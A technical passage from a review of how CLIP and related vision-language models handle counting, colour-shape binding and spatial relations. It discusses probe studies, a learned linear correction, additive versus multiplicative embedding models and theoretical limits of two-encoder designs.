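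The confusion matrix for CLIP shows that most of its errors were off by one and that its answers fell mostly between one and five, the most common range in the training data. A rough sense of quantity combined with knowledge of the usual answers would produce the same pattern. The low scores on two-step questions are weak evidence about CLIP in particular, because NS-VQA did almost as badly even when given the true list of objects. Dahlgren Lindström and Abraham attribute NS-VQA's failure to the part that translates questions into programs.

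CLEVR-Math doesn't show whether a contrastive model can add, because it involves extra training, supplies one of the numbers in words, and lacks a baseline given only the question. No clean caption-matching test with two visible groups, like the apple example sketched earlier, seems to exist yet.

### Counting in models that answer in words

Many vision-language models that answer in words also start from an image encoder trained on image-caption pairs, but their later layers usually receive a vector for each patch or small block of patches instead of one for the whole picture. If such a model miscounts, the encoder could have missed the objects, or the later layers could have failed to use its output.

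Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested counting with pictures of Go boards in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. The task was to count the black stones, and the number of white stones varied so that a model couldn't rely on the total. They trained a small model from scratch to count characters in text up to 99 but stones only up to 49. It counted up to 49 stones perfectly but never got a higher number right, although it had learned the words for those numbers from the text.

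To see what the encoder had learned, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, one board position at a time, whether the position holds a black stone. Adding up these predictions gave the right total even for 120 stones. For boards within the training range, they also masked the vectors of one to five stones, and the model's answer fell by exactly that number. The model therefore used these vectors to count. It could also tell whether a board with more than 49 stones matched a text with the same number of characters, with over 70% accuracy for much of the range up to 99.

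Pang and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. The probe's total was off by less than 0.1 on average, but the model's answers became unreliable above about five stones and were almost never right at 15. They conclude that the model's later stages receive the quantity but fail to turn it into the right number word.

That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to CLIP. The probe only recognises single stones, each of which fills exactly one of the encoder's output positions, and the researchers' code adds them up. The result shows that the encoder keeps the objects apart, but not that it holds a total. In CLIP, the encoder itself has to compute any total and keep it in the class token. CLIP could therefore encode every apple and still lose the count before the image is compared with the caption.

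In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably counted simple shapes, such as triangles and circles, when a picture contained only one type, but often failed when it combined several. Counting one type among others also requires the model to pick out the right objects, the step that the task of counting only the red cubes was meant to isolate.

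General-purpose systems are not limited to CLIP's scores. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 51% of photographs of 8 to 80 objects and was off by 3.2 on average. Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 24% of these photographs and for 74% of photographs with two to ten objects. The improved CLIP scored a similar 76% on CountBench, but it chose among nine captions, while Sonnet 5 had to produce the number itself.

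In Chapus and colleagues' computer-drawn videos, many models did best when the correct count was a number they often gave as an answer, but the two commercial systems quickly became less accurate as the number of objects grew. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 95% of the time with five objects and 7% with twenty. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% with five objects to below 20% with eighteen or more. Each model saw ten frames from a moving camera, and some objects were out of view in some frames, so it had to avoid counting the same object twice. People who saw the same ten frames counted the objects exactly in about 91% of a sample of the videos.

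## What probes recover from CLIP's image and text embeddings

CLIP's caption matching is close to chance on CLEVR's swap captions, but probes can recover each object's colour from either the image or the text embedding. Further experiments help explain this gap and test how much can be concluded from a successful probe.

### Reading colours from each embedding

Koishigarina and colleagues ran caption matching and probes on the same two-object scenes. They generated some scenes with CLEVR's software and took others from PUG:SPAR, in which a game engine draws two animals side by side. The left animal is always blue or grass-textured, and the right one is always red or stone-textured. A probe could exploit that link between colour and side, so the team made a larger set, PUG:SPARE, in which any of 12 animals can have any of eight colours on either side.

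A separate probe predicted the colour of each kind of shape or animal. Each test scene showed two objects that never appeared together in training, though each object (a red cube, for example) had appeared with others. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-L/14 on test scenes. Random guessing would score 0.50 on choosing between the correct caption and its swapped version, and 0.12 on naming a colour (0.25 in PUG:SPAR). The last column shows the effect of a correction explained below.

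| Scenes | Caption matching | Image probe | Text probe | Matching after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On CLEVR, the probes also clearly beat the bag-of-concepts control. With up to ten objects in a scene, the text probes stayed above 0.8, while the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. A score of about 0.6 is still good, because an answer counted as correct only if it named every colour of the shape in question.

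Another experiment used pictures of green spheres and red cubes, and added a single red sphere to half of the pictures. Classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects, while caption matching and classifiers on an untrained CLIP stayed at chance. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence of binding, but it is weaker evidence than the colour probes. Without the red sphere, a picture has exactly as many red objects as cubes, and with it there is one more red object than cubes. A classifier could therefore detect the red sphere from an embedding that recorded the amount of red and the amount of cube separately.

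### How the score can miss what both vectors hold

Take a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, and a caption for each. Scale all four embeddings to length 1. Any two vectors can be written as their average plus or minus half their difference, so with $i$ and $j$ equal to 0 or 1,

$$\hat f(x_i)=c+(-1)^i h,\qquad \hat g(y_j)=c'+(-1)^j k$$

Here $c$ holds what the two pictures have in common, such as the presence of red, blue, a cube and a sphere, and $h$ holds what distinguishes them. The vectors $c'$ and $k$ do the same for the captions. Multiplying out gives the four matching scores, and the only term that depends on which caption goes with which picture is

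$$d=h^\top k$$

This is the same $d$ used to score paired items. Probes on the pictures and captions need only a usable $h$ and a usable $k$, respectively, but the matching score needs $h$ and $k$ to point in similar directions.

Suppose two pictures have the embeddings (0.98, 0.2, 0) and (0.98, −0.2, 0), and their captions have (0.98, 0, 0.2) and (0.98, 0, −0.2). The second number perfectly separates the pictures, and the third separates the captions. Yet all four matching scores are 0.96, so CLIP would match pictures to captions only at chance.

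Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of their image and text probes and found cosine similarities of 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. The two encoders mostly use different directions to represent the same information, and the contrastive loss does little to align them.

### A linear correction and where it stops working

If the directions differ, a linear map might line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced the score $f(x)^\top g(y)$ with

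$$f(x)^\top A\,g(y)$$

where $A$ is a 768 by 768 matrix that starts as the identity. They trained only $A$, with swap captions among the wrong answers, and left both encoders frozen. In the example above, $A$ would just have to move the caption's third number into second place, which would give the right caption a score of 1.00 and its swap 0.92. On real embeddings, matching accuracy rose to the values in the last column of the table. Leaving out the swap captions made no difference on CLEVR, probably because there are so few possible scenes that ordinary batches already contain many swaps.

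The team concludes that the encoders already had the binding information and were only poorly aligned. The accuracy on familiar objects supports a weaker claim. CLEVR has 24 coloured shapes and PUG:SPARE has 96 coloured animals, both far fewer than the embedding's 768 dimensions. If the text vectors for these objects are linearly independent, a matrix can map them to any chosen targets. So $A$ could work as a lookup table from the text vector for "red cube" to the image vector for a red cube, even if the encoders build these vectors in unrelated ways.

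$A$ failed on coloured shapes missing from its training data, as a lookup table would. Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on the dataset from *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, which withholds some coloured shapes from training, and accuracy on the withheld ones was 1.29%, about as low as after fine-tuning all of CLIP. When they reshuffled the data so that every coloured shape appeared in training, the corrected model reached 94.3%.

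The correction also works less well on photographs. With $A$ trained on COCO captions, the smaller ViT-B/32 improved from 0.63 to 0.69 on ARO's attribute task and from 0.62 to 0.74 on SugarCrepe's swaps, but its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 0.56 to 0.46. Some of the gain may come from learning which captions sound odd, since both benchmarks still contain text-only cues.

### Scenes as sums of objects

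Why should the correction fail on new objects when the probes work so well? Uselis and colleagues looked for an answer in how pretrained CLIP builds its embeddings. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. Then they tested whether a scene with objects $o_1$ and $o_2$ is close to the sum of the two object vectors,

$$f(x_s)\approx u_{o_1}+u_{o_2}$$

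and measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation between scenes that the sums reproduce. On CLEVR images, $R^2$ was 0.78, or 0.83 with a separate average for each of the object's two places in the scene's list. For captions, it was 0.90 and 0.92. Probes scored 0.96 on the rebuilt CLEVR embeddings, so the sums preserve nearly everything the probes use. The pattern held with three objects, though less tightly, with an $R^2$ of 0.72.

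This additive structure explains why a linear probe can recover the cube's colour. If the embedding of a red cube and a blue sphere is roughly a red-cube vector plus a blue-sphere vector, the probe for cubes only has to distinguish eight cube vectors, one for each colour.

The structure also allows edits to a scene's embedding. To turn a red cube into a green one, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the red-cube vector from the embedding and added the green-cube vector. On CLEVR, the nearest real embedding then belonged to the intended scene every time. With vectors taken from pictures of single objects, the edit worked 97% of the time. A pure bag of concepts couldn't support these edits, because it doesn't distinguish a scene from one with the same attributes swapped between objects.

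These figures cover only scenes whose two objects differ in both colour and shape. When the objects shared a colour or a shape, the edit reached the intended scene 38% of the time, or 8% when it used single-object vectors. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the contributions of similar objects overlap, so removing one disturbs the other. CLIP's embeddings are therefore sums of separate objects only when the objects share neither colour nor shape.

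CLIP's embeddings mostly encode individual concepts. On PUG:SPARE, a sum of one vector per colour and one per animal explained 71% of the variation in image embeddings, and a sum of vectors for whole objects explained 84%. The part that depends on which colour goes with which animal is smaller, and the matching score has to separate it from the rest.

### No simple rule for new objects

Each coloured shape has a vector, but that doesn't tell us how CLIP arrives at it. If a simple rule produced the vector for a red cube from "red" and "cube", one could learn the rule from other objects and use it to predict that vector. Uselis and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from a list of the colours and shapes of both objects. They withheld some objects from training, tested the network on scenes containing only the withheld objects,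 and ran probes on the predicted embeddings.

The probes recovered the concepts (colours and shapes) almost perfectly but not the objects. Across many network sizes, learning rates and amounts of training data, the best accuracy for objects was 0.17 with CLIP's image encoder and 0.21 with its text encoder, compared with 0.97 and 1.00 for concepts. Two methods based on decision trees did no better. A formula that multiplies concept vectors together also recovered concepts but almost no objects.

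Uselis and colleagues infer that CLIP maps concepts to objects in a complicated way that differs from one combination to the next, so the image and text encoders share no common rule. This would explain why the linear correction fails on new coloured shapes.

However, CLIP might have a rule for combining colour and shape that is too hard to infer from the few examples in this test. A network trained on 90% of the 24 coloured shapes sees only about 22 combinations. The same researchers' models trained from scratch do generalise to new objects, but the smallest of those sets had 400 possible objects, and the models needed to see about half. A test with many more colours and shapes would help to settle whether CLIP has such a rule.

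### What untrained encoders can do

A probe could also succeed for reasons unrelated to CLIP's training. To check this, Uselis and colleagues ran the same probes on an encoder with random weights. They also subtracted parts of the embeddings before retraining the probes. The table gives the accuracy on images for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and its untrained counterpart. Scoring uses the all-or-nothing recognition conditions given earlier, so guessing would almost never succeed.

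| Removed from the embedding | CLIP: concepts | CLIP: objects | Untrained: concepts | Untrained: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The vectors of its concepts | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| The vectors of its objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The vectors of other objects | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The untrained encoder identified both objects in 71% of the scenes. Training explains at most the improvement from 71% to 96%, and perhaps less, since an appendix table for what seems to be the same test gives CLIP 88%. A random network mixes the pixels but preserves differences between scenes, which a trained classifier can then use.

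After the team subtracted the concept vectors, a probe could still detect a red cube in the picture, but could no longer detect that something was red. Subtracting the average for "red" leaves parts specific to each red object, such as a red elephant or a red lion, and these parts cancel out across all red objects. A linear probe for "red" then has no common direction to use. The information is still in the embedding, so a failed linear probe does not prove that it is missing.

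The experiment shows less about the object vectors. Removing them reduced accuracy to almost nothing, and Uselis and colleagues conclude that they are responsible for object recognition. But each vector is an average over the scenes that contain an object, and a linear probe works by telling such averages apart. Subtracting the vectors would therefore ruin the probe on nearly any embedding, and it did so on the untrained encoder too.

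The control that subtracts the wrong objects' vectors is also flawed. The team assigned each object a fixed stand-in, so the subtracted vectors themselves contain information about which objects are present. This probably explains why the untrained encoder's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a general reason why probes can succeed on untrained networks. A known result about random features is that a linear readout of a wide enough random network can approximate almost any smooth property of the network's input. High probe accuracy alone therefore can't show that a network has learned the property.

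They also found that an untrained baseline can look weak merely because nobody tuned its probe. They drew scenes with four people and two animals and predicted the position of each from the embedding. DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, reached an $R^2$ of 0.88. Its untrained version reached 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a penalty tuned to the data.

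Kutluozen and colleagues recommend also predicting the embedding from the known properties, to measure how much of its variation they explain. For DINOv3's class token, object positions explained 18% of the variation, compared with 2% for the untrained version. For six vision transformers, including CLIP's ViT-B/16, the share explained was 14.5 to 23.5 percentage points higher than for their untrained versions. Sums of object vectors provide a similar check. On PUG:SPARE, they explained 75% of the variation for CLIP and 47% for the untrained encoder. Training therefore organises the embedding around objects, but this doesn't show that the matching score uses that organisation. That would require $d$ to be reliably positive, and accuracy near 50% on swap captions means it isn't.

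### Is there a direction for "three"?

The linear probe on CLEVR Counts reached 50 to 58%, but a probe trained on one kind of picture can't show whether CLIP represents number in general. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) compared four ways of showing two and three: dots, CLEVR spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. Within each kind, they paired every picture of two with a similar picture of three and took the difference between the embeddings. If "one more than two" corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, the cosine similarity between these differences should be well above that for random pairs.

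In CLIP, the average similarity between an embedding difference and the typical difference for the same kind of picture was 0.51 to 0.74. Between different kinds of picture, it was only 0.08 to 0.29, though always above the random baseline. A vision transformer trained on labelled images also had clear directions within each kind, but in 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds, the similarity was no higher than for random pairs. SigLIP's directions were more similar between kinds, with similarities of about 0.5 between dots and spheres.

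CLIP does seem to have a weak common direction, possibly because people write "three" in captions for all these kinds of picture. Covered area could also contribute, since a third dot and a third sphere both add to it unless the pictures control for it, and the overlap between dots and spheres is the largest for CLIP as well. The study covers only the step from two to three, so it gives little evidence about six and seven. It also compares images only with images, so it doesn't show whether this direction lines up with the difference between the captions for "two" and "three", as the matching score requires.

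Probes may also be able to recover the number of objects well before the final embedding. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark of 10,800 controlled synthetic images, applied probes to each layer of vision-language models that answer in words. The probes could recover the number early in the image encoders, and the differences between models arose mainly in the later stages that produce the answer. The paper describes this evidence as correlational, so the results don't show that the models use the number the probes found.

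### Left, right and word order

If an embedding stored each object's horizontal position in a linearly readable form, a linear probe could also read left-right order, because the sign of the difference between two positions shows which object is further left. Kutluozen and colleagues' position probes suggest that some vision transformers store enough position information for this, although their detailed results are for DINOv3.

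The linear correction is a more direct test for CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues trained $A$ on half of the What'sUp photographs, with captions that changed the spatial relation, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.54 (chance is 0.25). The same procedure raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.64 on the COCO photographs and from 0.47 to 0.55 on the GQA photographs (chance is 0.50 for both). So the embeddings hold some usable information about relations, but much less than about colours. Training $A$ on attribute swaps alone barely changed the spatial scores, which fits the earlier evidence that binding and position can fail separately.

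The text encoder may be part of the problem. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one word in captions built from annotated photographs, such as "on" to "beneath" or "red" to "blue". They trained a probe to identify the relation or colour in the original captions, then tested whether it identified the new one after the change. The table gives the probe's accuracy minus chance for CLIP's ViT-B/32.

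| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| The end marker's state, which becomes the caption embedding | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| The states of the changed word itself | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| A plain count of the words in the caption | 0.33 | 0.37 |

CLIP's text encoder clearly represents the relation word, but little of that information reaches the end marker. A simple word count would have kept five times as much. The captions make the task harder than usual because each has up to five sentences. When Garg and Shani cut each caption to the one sentence that changed, CLIP scored 52% as high as the word count on relations and 98% as high on colours.

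Garg and Shani also tested word order by swapping the two nouns in a caption, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", and training a probe to tell original captions from swapped ones. The probe was right 57.4% of the time. They treat this as an upper limit on how much order the embedding holds, because some of the success could come from plausibility. But the task can also underestimate order, because even an embedding that preserved it perfectly would not show whether an annotator wrote "the cup near the plate" or "the plate near the cup". A better probe would identify which object comes first.

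Details missing from CLIP's final image embedding may still be in its patch vectors. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) compares CLIP with models that use the same image encoder but answer in words. These models receive all 576 patch vectors from a ViT-L/14 with larger input images, and the paper attributes much of their advantage on fine visual detail to those vectors. In its tests of left and right, on and under, and front and behind, the best version of CLIP added the patch vectors and an explicit code for position. This version requires training new parts on top of CLIP, so its improvement reflects both what the patch vectors contain and what those parts learned.

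## What mathematics says a two-encoder model can and cannot represent

CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain binding information that the matching score does not use. This may be because CLIP learned mismatched image and text embeddings, or because comparing one image vector with one caption vector rules out binding altogether. Which explanation is correct depends largely on how an encoder combines the vectors for individual concepts.

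### Adding concept vectors

Suppose a text encoder has one fixed vector for each concept and adds up the vectors of the concepts in a caption. For "a red cube and a blue sphere", this gives

$$\mathbf{red}+\mathbf{cube}+\mathbf{blue}+\mathbf{sphere}=\mathbf{blue}+\mathbf{cube}+\mathbf{red}+\mathbf{sphere}$$

The right-hand side is the sum for "a blue cube and a red sphere". The caption and its swap have the same vector, so the binding margin is zero for every picture, however good the image encoder is. Rescaling the sum or passing it through more layers doesn't help, because both captions give those layers the same input.

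If only the image encoder works this way, the picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the same embedding as the picture with the colours swapped. The model then gives the same caption the higher score for both pictures, so it gets at most one of them right.

An additive model fails on relations in the same way. The sum $\mathbf{cube}+\mathbf{left}+\mathbf{sphere}$ stands for "a cube to the left of a sphere" and also for the opposite arrangement, "a sphere to the left of a cube". The caption "a sphere to the right of a cube" gets a different vector, although it describes the same scene as the first caption.

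CLIP isn't exactly additive. Its text encoder reads words in context, so "red" can contribute something different next to "cube" than next to "sphere". The measurements on CLIP also showed that a scene's embedding is closer to a sum of whole objects than to a sum of concepts. A sum of whole objects can still preserve which color belongs to which shape, as long as the vector for a red cube isn't just $\mathbf{red}+\mathbf{cube}$.

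### Multiplying colour and shape

Multiplication is a simple way to make an object's vector more than the sum of its parts. Take these four made-up concept vectors:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| red | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| blue | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| cube | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| sphere | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |

Adding all four gives (2, 0, 2, 0), whichever colour belongs to which shape. Now multiply each colour by its shape, element by element, and add the two objects:

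$$\mathbf{red}\odot\mathbf{cube}+\mathbf{blue}\odot\mathbf{sphere}=(0,2,0,-2)$$

$$\mathbf{blue}\odot\mathbf{cube}+\mathbf{red}\odot\mathbf{sphere}=(0,-2,0,-2)$$

These vectors are at right angles. If the image encoder builds its embedding by the same rule, the correct caption scores 1 and the swapped caption scores 0.

The same method works for relations if the encoder multiplies each object's vector by a vector for its side. "A cube to the left of a sphere" becomes $\mathbf{cube}\odot\mathbf{left}+\mathbf{sphere}\odot\mathbf{right}$. "A sphere to the right of a cube" describes the same scene and gives the same sum, while "a sphere to the left of a cube" gives a different one.

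Lo's (2026) preprint, *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, analyzes the case of many concepts. Lo assigns every object and attribute a random vector of 1s and −1s, and embeds a scene as the rescaled sum of its objects' products. For a scene of $k$ objects, the binding margin is close to $2/k$. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, it averaged 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight. A caption that replaces one attribute with an absent one scores only about $1/k$ below the correct caption, so swaps are easier to reject than replacements in such a model. On SugarCrepe, replacements are easier for real models to reject, which suggests that they don't build their embeddings this way.

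Lo proves that the margin stays within $19L$ of $2/k$ if $kL$ is at most 1/5, where $L$ is the largest accidental overlap between the random vectors. This guarantee is loose. For two-object scenes with CLEVR's three shapes and eight colours, the formula requires about 8,000 dimensions to ensure a positive margin with 95% confidence. But random vectors of 512 numbers typically overlap by only about 0.04, so CLIP's embedding size would probably be enough.

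The rule works only if both encoders use the same concept vectors. If they have separate random vectors, even a matching image and caption overlap no more than chance, and every margin disappears. This may be why the multiplication model in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* failed on new combinations, since CLIP's frozen image embeddings probably don't follow such a rule.

Multiplication also makes it harder to recognise individual objects, because the product of "red" and "cube" resembles neither. In Lo's simulations, scene embeddings made only of products ranked all the objects present above all the absent ones at most 1% of the time. Adding each object's own vector to its product raised this to 100% for small enough scenes, but halved the binding margin to about $1/k$. Recognising colours as well would presumably reduce the margin further. A model can therefore have both recognition and binding,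 but there is a trade-off between them. Uselis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from small models they trained from scratch, where the ones that learned to bind new combinations combined concepts by multiplication.

### A toy model of counting

A sum can also lose the number of objects. The following toy model only illustrates how and comes from no published work. Let the embedding of a picture with $n$ apples be

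$$\mathbf{b}+n\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a part that all the pictures share, $\mathbf{u}$ is the contribution of one apple, and the two are unit vectors at right angles. Let the caption for $m$ apples have the matching embedding $\mathbf{b}+m\,\mathbf{u}$. The matching score is then

$$\frac{1+nm}{\sqrt{(1+n^2)(1+m^2)}}$$

The score equals 1 when the caption gives the right number. The table shows the score when the caption is off by one, and the odds the model would give the right caption over the wrong one at CLIP's maximum multiplier of 100.

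| Numbers compared | Score of the wrong caption | Lead of the right caption | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.949 | 0.051 | 170 to 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.03 to 1 |

For a picture of three apples, "three apples" scores 0.010 higher than "two apples" but only 0.003 higher than "four apples". The cosine depends on the vectors' directions, and each extra apple turns the vector less than the one before. The turn is 18 degrees from one apple to two and about 0.6 degrees from nine to ten. The right caption always scores highest in this model, but for larger numbers its lead is so small that almost any other difference between the captions could outweigh it.

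Without the shared part, the embedding is $n\,\mathbf{u}$. The number of apples changes only its length, which the cosine ignores. More generally, the direction of a plain sum depends only on proportions, so two red and three blue apples give the same direction as four red and six blue ones.

A real model need not place its counts along this line. It could arrange the numbers from one to ten at equal steps of 9 degrees, which would give every correct caption a lead of 0.012 in cosine similarity over its neighbours. But adding an identical contribution for each apple doesn't produce this arrangement, so the encoder would need a further, nonlinear step to turn the total into an angle.

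### The claim that an ideal CLIP is impossible

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that CLIP's design itself is the problem. They list four conditions for an ideal model: recognising objects, binding attributes, representing locations and relations, and handling negation. They claim in the abstract that no embedding space can meet any two of these at once, but their proofs only show that recognition conflicts with each of the other three.

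The argument about binding starts with a picture of two objects, say a car and a ball. To satisfy recognition, Kang and colleagues choose the embedding that is as similar as possible to the car and the ball and as dissimilar as possible to everything else. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the best choice is the rescaled sum of the car vector and the ball vector. They then assume that a red car must stay close to a typical car, so its embedding is the car vector, slightly shrunk, plus a small amount of the text vector for "red". For a red car and a black ball, this gives an embedding proportional to

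$$(1-\epsilon)(\mathbf{car}+\mathbf{ball})+p\,\mathbf{red}+q\,\mathbf{black}$$

where $\epsilon$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. A black car and a red ball give the same expression, so the model can't tell the two pictures apart.

This is the additive model again, and it makes two assumptions that the conditions don't require. Recognition requires only that "car" and "ball" score higher than absent objects, which many embeddings achieve besides the one that does it best. And "red" need not shift a car and a ball in the same direction, as the multiplied vectors show. Kang and colleagues do test the second assumption by adding random noise to the shift, and in their simulations the two embeddings stay almost parallel. But random noise doesn't represent well a shift that depends systematically on both the colour and the object. Their binding condition also requires only that the cosine between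 the two pictures' embeddings be less than 1, so embeddings that are almost parallel still satisfy it.

The conclusion does not hold for CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes could tell which object has which colour, which would be impossible if pictures with swapped colours had the same embedding.

The argument about relations has a similar gap. Suppose one picture shows a cube and a sphere in the right half, with the cube on the left of the sphere. A second picture reverses their order, and a third keeps the order but moves both objects to the left half. The first picture should resemble the second because the objects are in the same half, and the third because they are in the same order. Let $\mathbf{t}_1$ and $\mathbf{t}_2$ be captions that place each object in the right half and $\mathbf{t}_3$ the caption "a cube to the left of a sphere". Kang and colleagues pull each picture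 towards its true captions and push it equally hard away from the false ones. The parts of the three embeddings that encode the arrangement are then proportional to

$$\mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{t}_2+\mathbf{t}_3,\qquad \mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{t}_2-\mathbf{t}_3,\qquad -\mathbf{t}_1-\mathbf{t}_2+\mathbf{t}_3$$

The last two vectors are exact opposites, so the first picture can't resemble both. The contradiction disappears if false captions have no effect on a picture's vector. The second and third pictures then get $\mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{t}_2$ and $\mathbf{t}_3$, and if the three caption vectors are at right angles to one another, the first picture resembles both. Each picture's true captions still score higher than its false ones.

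One measurement in the paper supports the idea that CLIP roughly adds up objects. In COCO photographs, the similarity between a picture and the names of its objects fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the similarity between those names and random-noise images. This shows that each object's contribution gets diluted, but not that binding is impossible.

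### Embeddings that meet the requirements

Lo restates the problem as two requirements. For each picture, the model must score the picture's own caption above the caption of any other scene by some fixed margin, and it must score the name of every object in the picture above the name of every absent object. The first requirement includes binding, because a swap caption describes another scene.

Embeddings can satisfy both requirements even in low dimensions. With $N$ dimensions and at least $N+2$ kinds of object, the requirements can hold for all scenes of up to $N/2$ objects, but no more. Scenes of two objects therefore need only four dimensions, and CLIP's 512 dimensions would allow scenes of up to 256 objects. Lo credits the mathematics behind this threshold to two earlier papers.

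Two-dimensional embeddings cannot represent every pair of objects. Suppose the names of four objects, A, B, C and D, lie in that order around a circle. No straight line separates A and C from B and D, so no picture embedding can rank both A and C above the other two. With enough dimensions, the names can be placed on a curve where a flat cut separates any small group from the rest. Each group then has a region of embeddings that rank its names highest. Each scene can have its own point in the region for its objects, shared by its picture and caption. The true caption then scores exactly 1, and every other caption, including the swap, scores less.

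The architecture alone therefore doesn't rule out binding, so any proof that a two-encoder model can't bind must add an assumption, as the additive model does. Lo's construction is essentially a lookup table. It shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that training would find them or that they would extend to new combinations. The guaranteed margin could also be extremely small.

### A limit for nested descriptions

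Lo goes on to prove three limits, each under its own extra assumption. The first concerns captions that nest one description inside another, such as a scene made of two groups that each contain two objects. Suppose an encoder represents this as a tree. At each branching point, it multiplies each part by a vector for its position, adds up the parts and rescales the result to length 1. If every branching point has $b$ parts and the tree is $D$ levels deep, exchanging two objects at the bottom lowers the similarity between the old and new embeddings by

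$$2\,b^{-D}$$

The exchange changes two of the $b$ parts at the lowest level, which lowers the similarity by $2/b$. Each level above mixes the changed part with $b-1$ unchanged ones, which divides this margin by $b$. With two parts per level, the margin is 1 for one level, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0.125 for four.

Eventually, the accidental overlap between random vectors obscures the difference. Lo finds that with 512 dimensions and two parts per level, an encoder could resolve between two and about four levels, depending on how much noise one tolerates, and ordinary sentences can reach that depth.

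Reusing the same position vectors at every level causes a further problem. The encoder multiplies both the left object of the right-hand group and the right object of the left-hand group by the vectors for "left" and "right", and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Swapping these two objects therefore leaves the embedding almost unchanged, no matter how many dimensions it has. Using different position vectors at each level solves this.

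The formula is exact only if distinct vectors don't overlap at all. For a finite number of dimensions, Lo proves an approximate version except for one step. That step requires the overlaps to stay small at every level with high probability, but the proof covers only their average size. Simulations agree with the formula. The limit applies only to encoders that build nested descriptions this way, and nobody has shown that CLIP's encoder does. An encoder could also memorise any finite set of captions.

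### How little the training loss rewards binding

The next limit concerns training and holds for any way of scoring pictures and captions. It assumes a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per picture. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ the probability that a randomly chosen caption happens to contain the same concepts in another arrangement. Take any model that binds, and replace each of its scores with the average over all arrangements of the caption's words. The result is a bag-of-concepts model, and Lo proves that its loss exceeds the original model's by at most

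$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest lead in score of the true caption over captions with different concepts, and $R$ is the largest difference in score between two arrangements of the same words. The first term covers the rare cases where the wrong caption is a rearrangement of the true one. The averaged model gives both captions the same score, so its loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the original model's loss is at least zero. In all other cases, averaging shrinks the true caption's lead by at most $2R$, and the second term bounds the resulting increase in loss.

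If the combined rate is 0.001, the first term is about 0.0007. A model that ignored the lead would have a loss of 0.69, so learning to bind improves the loss by about a thousandth of that. Even consistently preferring the swap caption adds little to the loss, about $\pi$ times the average gap between the scores of the right caption and its swap.

The bound is informative only if the second term is also small. That term is about 0.0003 when $\Delta=10$ and $R=1$, but it is 1 when $\Delta=2$ and $R=1$, which is more than the loss of a model that guesses. Lo argues that $R$ is small in practice because real text encoders place a caption close to its swap. However, CLIP multiplies its scores by up to 100, so the distance of about 0.24 that Lo measured for ViT-B/32 shows only that $R$ is at most 24. $R$ is probably much smaller, but the argument depends on measuring it directly.

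CLIP's own loss also compares each picture with 32,767 wrong captions, a case Lo leaves open. If one caption in a million were a rearrangement of the right one, about 3% of pictures would still have one in their batch. The simplified bound therefore probably understates how often training rewards binding, although the incentive remains weak. An encoder may still learn to bind as a by-product of something else, and the probes suggest that each of CLIP's encoders did so to some extent. Training with swap captions raises $\pi$ directly.

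### How far apart a caption and its swap can be

The remaining limit comes from a demand that conflicts with binding. A useful text encoder should give similar embeddings to captions with similar content, and a caption and its swap share all their words. Lo compares both with a neutral caption that lists the same concepts without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If both have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\delta$ with this neutral caption, then for any picture

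$$\text{binding margin}\;\le\;\|\hat g(y)-\hat g(y')\|\;\le\;2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

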